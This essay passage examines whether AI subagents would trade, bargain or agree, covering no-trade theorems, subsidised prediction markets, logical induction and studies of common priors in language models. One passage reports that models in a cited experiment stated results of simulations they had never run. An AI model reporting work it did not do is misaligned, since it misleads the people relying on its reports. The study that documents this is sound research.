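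Then a test comes back positive. Both subagents think this happens 80% of the time if the method works and 20% if it doesn't, so A's probability rises to 6/7, about 86%, and B's to 8/11, about 73%. They openly disagree, yet they still have nothing to trade. Their earlier bets already accounted for their different priors, and the result multiplies both subagents' odds by four, so each now values a unit payable on success at four times a unit payable on failure.

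Subagents that agree about the facts can still bet against each other if they read the evidence differently. In an example from Morris, Alice and Bob both consider two states equally likely, and only Alice sees a signal of which one holds. She thinks the signal is right 3/4 of the time, and he thinks 2/3. She names a state, and he pays her $24 if she is right and receives $60 if she is wrong. Alice expects to gain (3/4 × 24) − (1/4 × 60) = $3, and Bob expects to gain (1/3 × 60) − (2/3 × 24) = $4. Morris describes Alice as overconfident relative to Bob. Sharing the signal would not remove the bet, because they disagree about how reliable it is.

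The no-trade result requires even less agreement among the subagents when the signal is public. Milgrom and Stokey show that with smooth, concave utility functions, a public signal leads to no further trade exactly when everyone agrees on how much more likely the signal is under one fact than under another. A might think that the test returns no result one time in ten, and B one time in two. If both believe that missing results are equally common whether or not the method works, a pass still multiplies both subagents' odds that it works by four.

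This kind of betting is impossible on some securities, whatever the agents' priors. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition on a security to ensure that agents can never have common knowledge that they expect different values from it. The simplest case is a security that is worth the same in every state of the meet's cell, because everyone then knows its value.

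### Subagents that have already divided their resources

For subagents, the second condition means that they have agreed who gets what before they start work. If they share a prior and every unit of compute is worth the same to each of them in every state, any division that leaves no compute idle satisfies it. If A needs extra compute when the method fails, the agreement must already include B's promise to help, or they will still have a good reason to trade later. A new kind of task that the agreement didn't cover would also give them a reason to trade.

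When priors differ, the settlement can leave one subagent with nothing. Risk-neutral subagents who put the method's chance of working at 60% and 40% would keep betting until one had nothing left to stake. At even odds, A would hold all 100 units if the method worked and none if it failed. That division is optimal by their own priors, and the theorem then guarantees only that they will not trade again.

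Risk aversion is a natural assumption for a subagent that can always do something useful with a few more units, but it fails where there are thresholds. A subagent that holds 50 units and needs 60 to run anything would benefit from betting 10 of them on a fair coin flip.

The theorem also assumes that subagents update by Bayes' rule. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) considers traders who follow a wider family of updating rules. These rules can lead to different beliefs when public information is more complicated than the news that some event has happened. In one example, two traders start with 5 units of a good in each of three states and have the same risk-averse tastes. After receiving this more complicated kind of information, both strictly prefer a contract that gives one trader 5.30 units in the second state and 4.81 in each of the others, and gives the other trader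 4.70 in the second state and 5.19 in each of the others.

Green (2012), in *Events Concerning Knowledge*, points out that the published proofs do not cover uncountably many states, which standard models of asset prices use, and that nobody had extended them. This gap matters little for subagents that run on a digital computer with finite memory.

The remaining condition, common knowledge that the trade is acceptable, is probably the hardest for real subagents to meet. Repeated interaction may partly replace it. Fudenberg and Levine (2005) used the theory of learning in games in *Learning and Belief Based Trade* to derive no-trade results without assuming that gains from trade are common knowledge. But in a single encounter, common knowledge makes a large difference.

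### Five signals

Milgrom and Stokey show how large with an example in which two risk-neutral agents, A and B, share a prior. The question is again whether a method works. One of five signals occurs. A can tell only whether it is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}, and B only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5}. In the bet, B pays A one unit if the method works, and A pays B one unit if it fails. The second and third columns below give the joint prior probability of each signal and outcome.

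| Signal | Method works | Method fails | A's signals | A's probability of winning | B's signals | B's probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | {1, 2} | 5/9 | {1} | 1/5 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | {1, 2} | 5/9 | {2, 3} | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | {3, 4} | 2/3 | {2, 3} | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | {3, 4} | 2/3 | {4, 5} | 5/9 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | {5} | 1/5 | {4, 5} | 5/9 |

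Suppose signal 3 occurs. A knows the signal is 3 or 4. Across those two signals, the method works with probability 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20 and fails with probability 0.10, so A gives itself a 2/3 chance of winning. B knows the signal is 2 or 3 and, by the same arithmetic, also gives itself a 2/3 chance. Naive subagents, who consider only their own information, both accept.

A subagent with what Milgrom and Stokey call first-order sophistication considers what it can learn from the other side's acceptance. A reasons that B would accept whether the signal is 3 or 4, because B would put its own chance of winning at 2/3 in the first case and 5/9 in the second. A therefore learns nothing from B's acceptance, and bets. B reasons the same way about signals 2 and 3, and also bets. Each knows that the other finds the bet attractive and still thinks it has the better side.

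Full reasoning rules out the bet at the ends of the table first, then works inward. At signal 1, B knows the signal and refuses. If A knows only that the signal is 1 or 2, the bet can therefore take effect only at 2, where A wins just a quarter of the time, so A refuses. At signal 5, A knows the signal and refuses. If B knows only that it is 4 or 5, the bet can take effect only at 4, where B also wins a quarter of the time, so B refuses. When A sees "3 or 4", it can work out that B will accept only if the signal is 3. B, seeing "2 or 3", reaches the same conclusion about A. At signal 3 the method is equally likely to work or fail, so the bet is fair and risk-neutral subagents are indifferent to it. With even slight risk aversion, both decline, whereas naive and first-order reasoners would still accept.

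The naive pair would bet at signals 2, 3 and 4, which together occur half the time. A loses on average at signal 2 and gains as much at signal 4, so neither profits over many rounds, although each expects an advantage every time it accepts. The two share a prior and apply Bayes' rule correctly to what they see, so frequent bets between subagents don't prove that their priors differ. Each subagent may be failing to consider what the other's acceptance implies.

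For financial markets, Morris instead suggests giving up the common prior and keeping the assumption that traders learn from each other's willingness to trade. He considers the volume of trade too large to explain without differences in belief. Experimenters have since run betting games of this type in the laboratory, where they can control the prior.

### What price changes reveal

If the subagents trade through a market before any information arrives, and the market reopens afterwards, the theorem implies that their holdings need not change, though prices can. Milgrom and Stokey's Theorem 2 proves that there is always an equilibrium in which the price of a unit payable under fact θ changes in proportion to the probability, given θ, of everything the subagents have jointly observed. In the logarithmic example, units payable on success and on failure first trade one for one, and after the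 positive test a unit payable on success is worth four payable on failure. If only A had seen the test, B could multiply its own odds of success, 2 to 3, by four and reach 8 to 3, the same 73% as before, without knowing A's prior, tastes or holdings. Theorem 3 shows that if traders are strictly risk-averse and have smooth utility functions, a trader's private signal no longer alters its beliefs once it has seen the price change, even in equilibria where prices reveal only part of the pooled information. This is strange, because a signal that earns nothing is not worth paying for, and it is unclear how the price could reflect a signal on which nobody trades. Milgrom and Stokey acknowledged the problem and thought that only a model of how prices form could solve it. A prediction market among subagents with a common prior has the same difficulty, which is why it needs a subsidy.

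### Haggling

A common prior removes speculative conflict but not haggling. Suppose that A holds a reserved block of compute that B might put to better use. The block is worth v_A to A and v_B to B, and each knows only its own value. Their common prior is that the two values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The no-trade theorem doesn't apply because its second condition fails. Before learning their values, both would prefer a contract that gave the block to whoever valued it more. B's eagerness to buy also isn't bad news for A, since A's value for the block doesn't depend on what B thinks of it.

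Even so, the two will sometimes fail to make a worthwhile exchange. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can move the block exactly when B values it more, if neither side ever expects to lose by taking part and no outsider adds money. They assume that both parties are risk-neutral and that their values are spread continuously over overlapping ranges. By the revelation principle, the proof can cover every procedure by considering only those in which each side reports its value honestly. Under any rules, a coordinator could ask each side for its value and then make the moves that side would have made. If a side could gain by lying to the coordinator, those moves would not have been its best ones.

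A coordinator could get honest reports by paying A the amount B reports and charging B the amount A reports whenever B's report is higher. Neither could gain by lying, because each side's report affects only whether the exchange happens, not what that side pays or receives. But the coordinator would lose v_B − v_A on every exchange, for an expected loss of 1/6, equal to the entire expected gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller expected subsidy is enough.

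In this example, their result implies that without a subsidy the two values must differ by at least 1/2 on average when an exchange happens. If the block moved whenever B valued it more, the average difference would be only 1/3, so the procedure has to rule out the least valuable exchanges. If it allows an exchange only when B's value is higher by at least c, the average difference is c + (1 − c)/3, which reaches 1/2 when c = 1/4. A difference of d has density 1 − d, so the expected gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64.

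| Procedure | The block moves when | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, with a subsidy | v_B > v_A | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |
| Best without a subsidy | v_B ≥ v_A + 1/4 | 9/64 ≈ 0.141 |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | v_A < 1/2 < v_B | 1/8 = 0.125 |

The best procedure prevents 44% of the worthwhile exchanges but loses only about 16% of the possible gain, because the exchanges it prevents have small gains. In a simple game that achieves this, both sides name a price at the same time, and they trade at the average if B's price is at least as high as A's. In equilibrium, A asks for 2/3 of its value plus 1/4, and B offers 2/3 of its value plus 1/12. If the block is worth 0.5 to A and 0.7 to B, A asks for about 0.58, B offers 0.55, and they don't trade. Neither has a false belief or has made a mistake. A asks for more than the block is worth to it because the chance of a higher price outweighs the risk of losing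 the sale.

The loss can be larger in other cases, but Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best procedure achieves at least half of the ideal gain for any independent distributions of the two values, and that no higher fraction holds in general. Earlier work had shown only that the worst-case fraction was between 0.317 and 0.736. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, found that a fixed price can also achieve at least half of the possible gain when the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

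Whether bargaining fails also depends on what the two sides want. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a case in which no gains from trade are lost. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile exchange. Garratt and Pycia argue in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the impossibility relies on the assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same to a party however much money it has, and that efficient trade becomes possible if the parties are risk-averse enough. Risk aversion, which stops subagents from speculating, may therefore help them bargain. The loss also tends to vanish when there are many buyers and sellers, and subagents that could inspect each other's values would not face the problem.

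Private information about a shared fact can also block a useful exchange, by the same inference that stops speculative bets. In a model that Morris presents, a buyer values an item slightly more than the seller does, and both know this, but each faces a small chance that the other has learned something important about the item's worth. Suppose that an uninformed buyer gains 1 unit from an ordinary purchase and loses 50 if the seller knew that the item was bad. If the chance of an informed seller is 1%, the buyer expects to gain 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49 units and buys. At 2%, the buyer expects 0.98 − 1.00 = −0.02 units and declines, even though an informed seller is very unlikely.

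## Why a prediction market among subagents with one prior needs a subsidy

Richard Ngo and other proponents of the subagent picture suggest that subagents combine their different knowledge through an internal prediction market. Subagents would trade shares that each pay 1 unit if a statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the system would treat the price of a share as its probability for that statement. Subagents would buy shares they think are too cheap and sell shares they think are too expensive. Ngo prefers this to a weighted average of the subagents' stated probabilities, because averaging lets subagents gain by misreporting. In a market they could also specialise in the topics they know best, and profit by correcting prices that contradict each other.

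The no-trade theorem applies to the proposal if the subagents share a prior, have no reason to insure one another and trade only among themselves. If one of them offered to buy, the others would take the offer as a sign of good news and decline to sell, so the price would stay close to the prior and reveal little. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) calls this the irrational participation problem. It also describes a thin market problem, in which one person knows something about a question, everyone else is aware of knowing nothing about it, and an ordinary market cannot obtain that person's information.

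Prediction markets among people seem to work anyway. Hanson reports that internal markets at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales in 6 of 8 comparisons. He thought people might speculate so much because irrationality is widespread, or because some of them bet to show off their expertise. Subagents that reason well and share a prior would not trade for either reason. Ostrovsky (2012) notes in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* that there would be no trading without some source of profits, and he studies two sources. One is noise traders, who buy and sell at random and lose money to better-informed traders. The other is an automated market maker whose expected loss is limited.

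### A market maker with a bounded loss

Hanson's remedy was an automated market maker based on a scoring rule, a formula that rewards a forecaster according to the probabilities she reported and what then happened. A scoring rule is proper if she expects the highest reward from reporting what she really believes. Under a market scoring rule, the subagents take turns with a single proper rule. Each may replace the current probability with its own, and once the outcome is known it receives the score of its own report minus the score of the report it replaced. However many subagents take part, the system pays in total only the score of the final probability minus the score of the starting one. If it scored each subagent separately, it would pay ten subagents for the same knowledge and still have ten answers to combine.

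In the logarithmic version, a subagent that moves the probability of the true outcome from p to p′ receives

b × ln(p′ ÷ p),

as *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) sets out. The system chooses the number b in advance. The payment is negative if the subagent lowered the probability of what actually happened.

The same rule can run as a shop that sells shares. Let qᵢ be the number of shares sold so far that pay 1 unit if outcome i occurs. *LOPMM* (2026) gives the cost function and the price of a share in outcome i as

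C(q) = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b)),

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) ÷ (e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b)).

A trade that takes the totals from q to q′ costs C(q′) − C(q). The prices always add up to 1, and the price of an outcome rises as traders buy its shares. The shop always quotes a price, so a subagent never has to find another subagent to take the other side of its trade.

If the market opens with no shares sold, the system can lose at most b ln n. C starts at b ln n, so the system collects C(q) − b ln n in total, and it pays out qᵢ if outcome i occurs. The price formula implies that qᵢ − C(q) = b ln pᵢ, so the loss is b ln n + b ln pᵢ. The second term is never positive because pᵢ cannot exceed 1.

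In this example, b = 100 and the market is on whether a new method will work. The market opens at 0.50, and the system can lose at most 100 × ln 2 = 69.3 units. A believes the method has an 80% chance of working. The table compares three trades.

| A moves the price to | Shares bought | Cost | Gain if the method works | Loss if it fails | Gain A expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 84.7 | 51.1 | 33.6 | 51.1 | 16.7 |
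| 0.80 | 138.6 | 91.6 | 47.0 | 91.6 | 19.3 |
| 0.90 | 219.7 | 160.9 | 58.8 | 160.9 | 14.8 |

A does best by moving the price to its own probability. It wants to trade even if every other subagent knows that it is well informed, because its expected gain comes from the system and not from them.

Suppose B then moves the price from 0.80 to 0.95, and the method works. B gains 17.2 units and A gains 47.0. The system pays the total of 64.2, the same as it would have paid one subagent for moving the price from 0.50 to 0.95. If B had instead moved the price back to 0.50, its loss would have equalled A's gain and the system would have paid nothing. The subsidy stays inside the larger system, so it wastes nothing if a unit of compute is equally useful wherever it is, though it moves compute from a common pool to the subagents that forecast well.

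Subagents also need enough resources to cover their losses, which is why Hanson requires a deposit. With 50 units, A could raise the price only to about 0.70. Setting b = 25 would let A reach 0.80 for 22.9 units and would limit the system's loss to 17.3. But A would expect to gain only 4.8 units, so it won't look for the evidence if the search uses more than that.

The number b therefore sets the price the system pays for information. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows that if the market opens at the system's own probabilities and the system accepts the final price, its expected payment is b times the fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Going from 50% to 80% removes 0.193 units of entropy, which gives the 19.3 that A expected. The forum post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* argues that b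 should reflect how important the question is, and that the system might lower it once key information becomes public. The opening price also affects what the system pays. If the shared prior were 40% and the market opened at 50%, the first subagent to arrive could expect 2 units for reporting what every subagent already believed.

A market on combinations of questions need not require a larger subsidy. Twenty yes-or-no questions have about a million joint outcomes, and with b = 100 a single market on all of them can lose at most 1,386 units, the same as twenty separate markets. Hanson also proves that under the logarithmic rule, a bet on A given B leaves the probability of B unchanged. With three or more outcomes, no other market scoring rule has this property. A subagent that knows only how a test result bears on the method can therefore bet on the method given the result without changing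 the system's estimate of the result. However, updating the prices of so many combinations can be computationally intractable in the worst case.

### When the price gathers everything

A subsidy gives each subagent a reason to trade, but the final price may still not reflect everything they know. In the matching-bits example, the price would stay at 0.50 even though the two subagents together know the answer.

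Ostrovsky identified which securities can fail in this way. A security is non-separable if, under some common prior, the traders always agree on its expected value whatever each has seen, even though its actual value may differ. All other securities are separable. He proved that the price of a separable security converges in every equilibrium to the value implied by the traders' combined information, but that for any non-separable security there is a prior and an equilibrium in which the price does not converge to that value. The theorem allows for traders who wait or mislead each other when that is profitable.

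The proof uses the beliefs of an outsider who sees every report, knows the traders' strategies and has no private information. These beliefs must eventually settle, because correctly updated probabilities cannot keep swinging forever. If they settled while two different values of the security still seemed possible, then by separability some trader could expect a profit from changing the price, and that profit would not shrink towards zero as the rounds went on. A trader that never took this profit would not be maximising its gains, so in equilibrium the beliefs must settle on a single value.

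Convergence may be slow, because a subagent might prefer to hold back. Suppose a market with b = 100 opens on the uneven version of the matching-bits example, in which the prior probability of a match is 0.52. If A reports honestly first, it expects to earn about 0.02 units, while B can then work out the answer and expects about 69.2, so each would rather go second. Earlier work that Ostrovsky reviews found that immediate honesty is an equilibrium when the traders' signals are independent given the answer, as when two subagents run separate noisy tests of the same method. When the signals are instead independent without conditioning on the answer, immediate honesty is generally not an equilibrium, and no equilibrium is sure to settle the question in a finite number of rounds. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) also describes the structure of the traders' information as crucial to their behavior.

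Better-chosen securities can solve the matching-bits problem. In *Designing Informative Securities*, Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan (2012) describe a political analyst who knows whether winning the Iowa caucus would make a candidate president or cost him the election, and an Iowan who knows who will win the caucus. With a uniform prior, a market on the presidency alone stays at 0.50. If there is also a market on the caucus, the Iowan trades there, and the analyst can then use the price change to trade correctly on the presidency. A system for judging whether a plan is safe may therefore have to run markets on intermediate facts that are useful only for making that judgment.

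Chen and colleagues prove that a market guaranteed to reveal an event's probability, whatever each trader has seen, needs at least n − 1 securities, where n is the number of states in which the event occurs or the number in which it doesn't, whichever is smaller. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 states, so an event that occurs in half of them requires at least 511 securities. If the designer knows what each trader can observe, and the traders' combined information identifies the state, one security is enough. It assigns a different power of ten to every signal that any trader could receive and pays the sum for the signals that occurred, so the digits of the final price show what everyone saw. The designer of an AI system may know which subagent reads which file, so this approach is more realistic there than in a public market, though the payouts would be very unequal.

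The traders might also be able to buy further evidence. In *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) give an example with a security worth 0, 1, 2 or 3. Two traders are stuck at a price of 1.5, although their combined information determines the value. If the first buys a noisy signal and moves the price to 1.2, the second can rule out one of the two states it had thought possible. It then moves the price to 0, the correct value, and profits from a signal that the first trader paid for. They prove that when signals are cheap enough, the equilibrium price of a security that pays a different amount in every state always comes to reflect all the traders' information, for any traders and any initial information.

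The result does not extend to most yes-or-no questions. If at least two states make the answer yes and at least two make it no, then for some traders and priors the market can fail at any positive signal cost, however small. This happens because traders who already agree that the answer is almost certainly yes have too little to gain from checking. Their price is usually close to the truth, but it is badly wrong in the rare states where the answer is no. For a question about safety, those states may matter most, so a security on the amount of damage may be better than one on whether any damage occurs.

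These guarantees assume that traders have precise probabilities. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) studied traders who have imprecise beliefs and are ambiguity averse, meaning that they dislike bets with unknown odds. With such traders, markets in separable securities can fail to aggregate information, and the market maker's opening price can influence how much information the market aggregates. The study found the same effects in laboratory markets. It also defines a narrower class, the strongly separable securities, for which aggregation still works.

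The guarantees also assume a common prior. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* gives an example in which two traders with different priors value the same security at 1/3 and −1/3, and neither learns anything from the other's report. Under a market scoring rule, each would keep moving the price back to its own estimate.

### Logical induction

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues built a market in 2016 that does not assume a common prior. Their method, logical induction, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The market sets prices for statements each day while a separate process gradually proves theorems. The traders are computer programs that together cover every trading strategy a program can carry out efficiently, and most of them have nothing resembling a prior. For example, one might buy any statement that fits a numerical pattern, and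 another might sell whenever the prices of a statement and its negation add up to more than 1.

Each trader has a budget, and traders further down the list get less weight, so the total at stake is finite. Each trader's orders must vary smoothly with prices, so the market maker can find prices at which the combined orders would gain almost nothing, whatever the truth turns out to be. The amount they could gain halves each day, so the traders as a group can never gain more than 1 unit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. Each statement's price therefore converges, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability.

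The market maker in logical induction accepts a bounded loss, as the logarithmic market maker does, but for a different purpose. The logarithmic market maker's loss pays rational subagents to reveal information through trade, which they would otherwise have no reason to do. The programs in logical induction need no such payment because they place their orders whether or not a careful reasoner would. Programs that predict well profit mainly at the expense of those that predict badly, which take the place of noise traders. Ngo's proposal draws on logical induction, so its internal market could run without a subsidy if the subagents were varied rules of thumb that bet on whatever they predict. The system will have to pay subagents more to trade as they come closer to being careful reasoners with one prior.

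## Whether shared training gives subagents a common prior

Aumann's theorem assumes a common prior, and so do most of the guarantees for markets that pay subagents for information. Shared training seems the obvious way for subagents to get one, but every subagent's probabilities would have to come from a single distribution over the facts and everything each subagent might observe. The subagents would also have to know this about each other, because subagent A can learn from subagent B's estimate only if A knows what B would have estimated after different observations.

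An observer can partly check for a common prior without knowing what it is, because subagents that share a prior and have the same evidence must give consistent probabilities. Suppose one puts 60% on the method working and another, with the same evidence, puts 50% on its failing. An outsider could sell each a contract that pays 1 unit if the outcome it bet on occurs, at a price equal to its own probability. The system would pay 1.10 units and get back exactly 1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and one exists whenever the probabilities break the basic rules of probability.

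### Copies of one set of weights

Suppose a system runs several copies of one language model on different parts of a task. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, serve as the prior, and the text each copy reads is its private information.

In one sense, copies of a language model share a prior by construction. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), so its weights define a single distribution over texts, and each copy's predictions follow from it. But the agreement and no-trade theorems need a distribution over facts. When a copy writes that a method has a 70% chance of working, nothing guarantees that this number is consistent with the numbers other copies write in other conversations.

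A common prior often doesn't fit the probabilities that models give. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film scoring at least 95% on a review site. They tested three rules: probabilities of exclusive outcomes that cover every case must add up to 1, an event can't be less likely than another that implies it, and two descriptions of one event must get the same probability. When they asked each question in a fresh chat, almost every pairing of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios. Within a single chat, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

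The fresh chats had the same weights and no private evidence, so a common prior would have required their answers to be consistent with one another. The figures count conflicts regardless of size, and many may have been small. Still, shared training should work best in this case. A copy can predict how another copy would read some evidence by answering the same question itself, but this helps only if separate copies answer alike.

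Copies of a model can also give different answers because their prompts are worded differently. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) collected repeated estimates of unknown quantities. With the same question and prompt, a model's errors varied independently around its typical error on that question. Using a different version of the prompt in some runs shifted all the answers in a run together, and in six models these shifts accounted for up to 11% of the variance in errors. Rewording a question provides no evidence about the quantity, so a copy that changes its answer because of the wording is acting as if it had a different prior.

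### Whether models update by Bayes' rule

Copies that agreed before reading anything could still depart from a common prior by updating badly. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests for this with a condition that every Bayesian must meet. Suppose a model has read 50 coin flips, gives heads a 30% chance, and then continues the sequence itself. The invented flips add no information about the coin, so the model's prediction, averaged over many continuations, should stay at 30%. The same principle applies to what A should expect B to reply when they exchange estimates.

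Over 25 invented coin flips, most of the models tested, from Llama 2 to GPT-4, stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian. Over 100 flips, they left that range more often. In a test with numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Long runs are a harsh test because a model with a 1% chance of a lapse on each flip has a 63% chance of at least one lapse in 100 flips. But the numerical test was only 50 draws long, so accumulated lapses probably don't explain all of the failures.

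Later work applied the condition to tasks other than coin flips. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses it in question answering, checking whether a model's probabilities for the possible answers stay the same on average as it reads its own output. *Martingale Score* (2025) regresses each change in belief on the previous belief. For a Bayesian the slope is zero, because her current belief cannot predict the direction of her next update. A positive slope means that reasoning tends to entrench the model's existing belief. Neither test requires knowing the correct answers, so a designer could run both on subagents while they work.

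How well a model updates depends heavily on how much it can compute. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds of fictional proteins, each with eight classes, and told the model the prior and the exact probability of every experimental result. The model chose experiments and tried to identify the class. Models that answered without reasoning first ended up giving the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian did. With reasoning, recent models computed almost exact posteriors, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal Bayesian throughout. In harder worlds with no exact formula, models reported the results of simulations they had never run. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the ideal in these worlds once it could run the simulation in Python.

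Models that can reason and use tools now have little trouble with the arithmetic of updating. Starting from the same prior is harder, and the protein experiment avoided this problem by putting the prior in the prompt. A system could do the same for its subagents, which would also tell each of them what prior the others started with. But the experiment also supplied the probability of every result, and people usually can't specify those probabilities for a real task.

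### Models fine-tuned from one base

Suppose the subagents are specialists, each fine-tuned from the same base model. If fine-tuning were conditioning, changing the model's probabilities exactly as Bayes' rule does, the base model's predictions would be the common prior, and each specialist's private information would be its fine-tuning examples and whatever it reads at work. But fine-tuning adjusts the weights step by step to raise a score, and the result depends on which score is used.

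*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared two models fine-tuned from one base by the same procedure. Over five rounds, each model recommended one of three flights to a user, learning the user's preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time from the user's choices. One model trained on the user's true choices, and the other trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which sometimes guessed wrong.

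The model trained on the Bayesian's recommendations later agreed with the Bayesian 84% of the time, against 69% for the model trained on the truth. The base model's agreement was close to chance, which is one third. The researchers also trained probes, simple models that read a quantity off a network's internal activity, to recover what each network had inferred about the user. After four rounds of identical evidence, the beliefs recovered from the first model were 0.25 away from the ideal ones and those from the second were 0.40 away, where 0 is a perfect match. The two models started from the same base model and read the same evidence, yet reached different conclusions.

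It is hard to save the common prior by counting the training signal as private information. A subagent can share private information, or at least reveal it through its estimates, but neither model has a list of its training examples to report. Each model would also need to know how the other would have turned out after different training.

Even the random seed, which fixes the order of the examples and other arbitrary choices, can change individual answers. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two fine-tuned models that are each 60% accurate but give the same prediction only 20% of the time. This is the lowest agreement possible at that accuracy, since both models must be right on at least 20% of questions.

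### The same data from different random starts

Unlike Aumann's agents, networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights begin with different priors, or something like them, and share all their information. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under one condition, agents with different priors who see the same data will converge in their predictions. If training made the networks' predictions converge in this way, those predictions could serve as a common prior for whatever the networks later read separately.

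QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* states the theorem. Let P and Q be two agents' probabilities for an endless sequence of observations, and suppose Q gives zero probability to every event to which P gives zero. Let dₙ be the largest gap, over all future events, between their probabilities after n observations. Under Q, dₙ shrinks to zero with probability one.

The proof follows the ratio Zₙ between the probability that Q gave to the first n observations and the probability that P gave to them. This ratio settles down to a limit Z, and the gap is

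dₙ = E_P[ |Z − Zₙ| given the first n observations ] ÷ 2Zₙ.

As Zₙ approaches Z, the numerator goes to zero, while the denominator stays above zero with probability 1 under Q. Informally, if the agents still expected different futures, new observations would keep favouring one agent's forecasts over the other's, and the ratio could not converge.

In a QuantEcon example, one agent starts out giving a coin an 11% chance of heads and another gives it 89%. After 600 flips, about 64% of them heads, their probabilities for the next flip differ by only about 1 percentage point. Their probabilities for events over the whole sequence of future flips still differ by up to 0.23, down from 0.99 at the start. That gap shrinks with the square root of the number of flips, so reducing it to 0.05 would take nearly 14,000 flips.

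The condition is that the agents agree on which events are possible (Miller and Sanchirico 1996, *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*). If one agent is certain that a coin is fair and the other is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time, no number of flips will change either agent's mind. Both consider every finite series of flips possible, but each rules out the long-run frequency that the other expects. Language models normally give every token some probability, so they never rule out a finite text, but the coin example shows that this is not enough to meet the condition. *Compatible Measures and Merging* covers a weaker kind of convergence, limited to predictions of the near future, that can happen without the condition.

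Neural networks are not Bayesian agents and their data are finite, so the theorem is only a guide to what to look for. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much the next-token predictions of models trained from different seeds differed throughout training. The predictions began close together, since an untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly. They then converged sharply, diverged sharply and slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never did. The models agreed more reliably on common words and function words like "the" and "of" than on rare words and content words.

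*PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty training runs of small language models, whose performance was largely stable across seeds. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) reused fifty such runs, ten at each of five sizes, to compare which parts of a text the models attend to. Each run's agreement with the average of the other nine rose from 0.78 for models with 14 million parameters to 0.95 at 160 million and 0.94 at 410 million. Both results suggest that size and data make the starting point matter less, although the second study measured attention, which is not the same as belief.

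If two subagents knew that they differed only in their random seed, they would have some reason to ignore that difference, which is the idea behind Hanson's argument about the origins of priors. No training objective requires them to ignore it.

### Evidence that can be read two ways

Subagents can make the same predictions about every observation and still disagree about what the observations mean. The usual defence of the common prior is that people learn from shared experience. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) concluded in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that this defence is weaker than economists presume.

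Their main example can be put in terms of the method. A and B watch the same endless series of tests. A initially gives the method a 1/3 chance of working, and B gives it 2/3. A is almost sure that a method that works passes about 70% of tests and one that doesn't work passes about 30%. B is almost sure the figures are 75% and 25%. Each also allows a tiny chance that the tests are uninformative, in which case every pass rate is equally likely whether or not the method works.

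| Long-run pass rate | A's final probability that it works | B's final probability that it works | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1/3 | about 0 | 1/3 |
| 30% | about 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 50% | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 70% | about 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 75% | 1/3 | about 1 | 2/3 |

A subagent becomes nearly certain if the pass rate is one that it expected. Otherwise it decides that the tests are uninformative and returns to its prior. At least one subagent learns nothing at every pass rate, so the gap between their beliefs never falls below 1/3. Before the tests begin, each is almost certain that it will find out the truth and that the other will not. The disagreement persists even if the expected rates are closer together, say 70% and 70.1%, as long as each subagent is sure enough of its own figure.

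Meanwhile, A and B come to agree on how many future tests the method will pass, as Blackwell and Dubins would predict. But their beliefs are not concordant, because they disagree about how likely each result is if the method works. The no-trade theorem therefore does not rule out trade between them, even though every signal is public.

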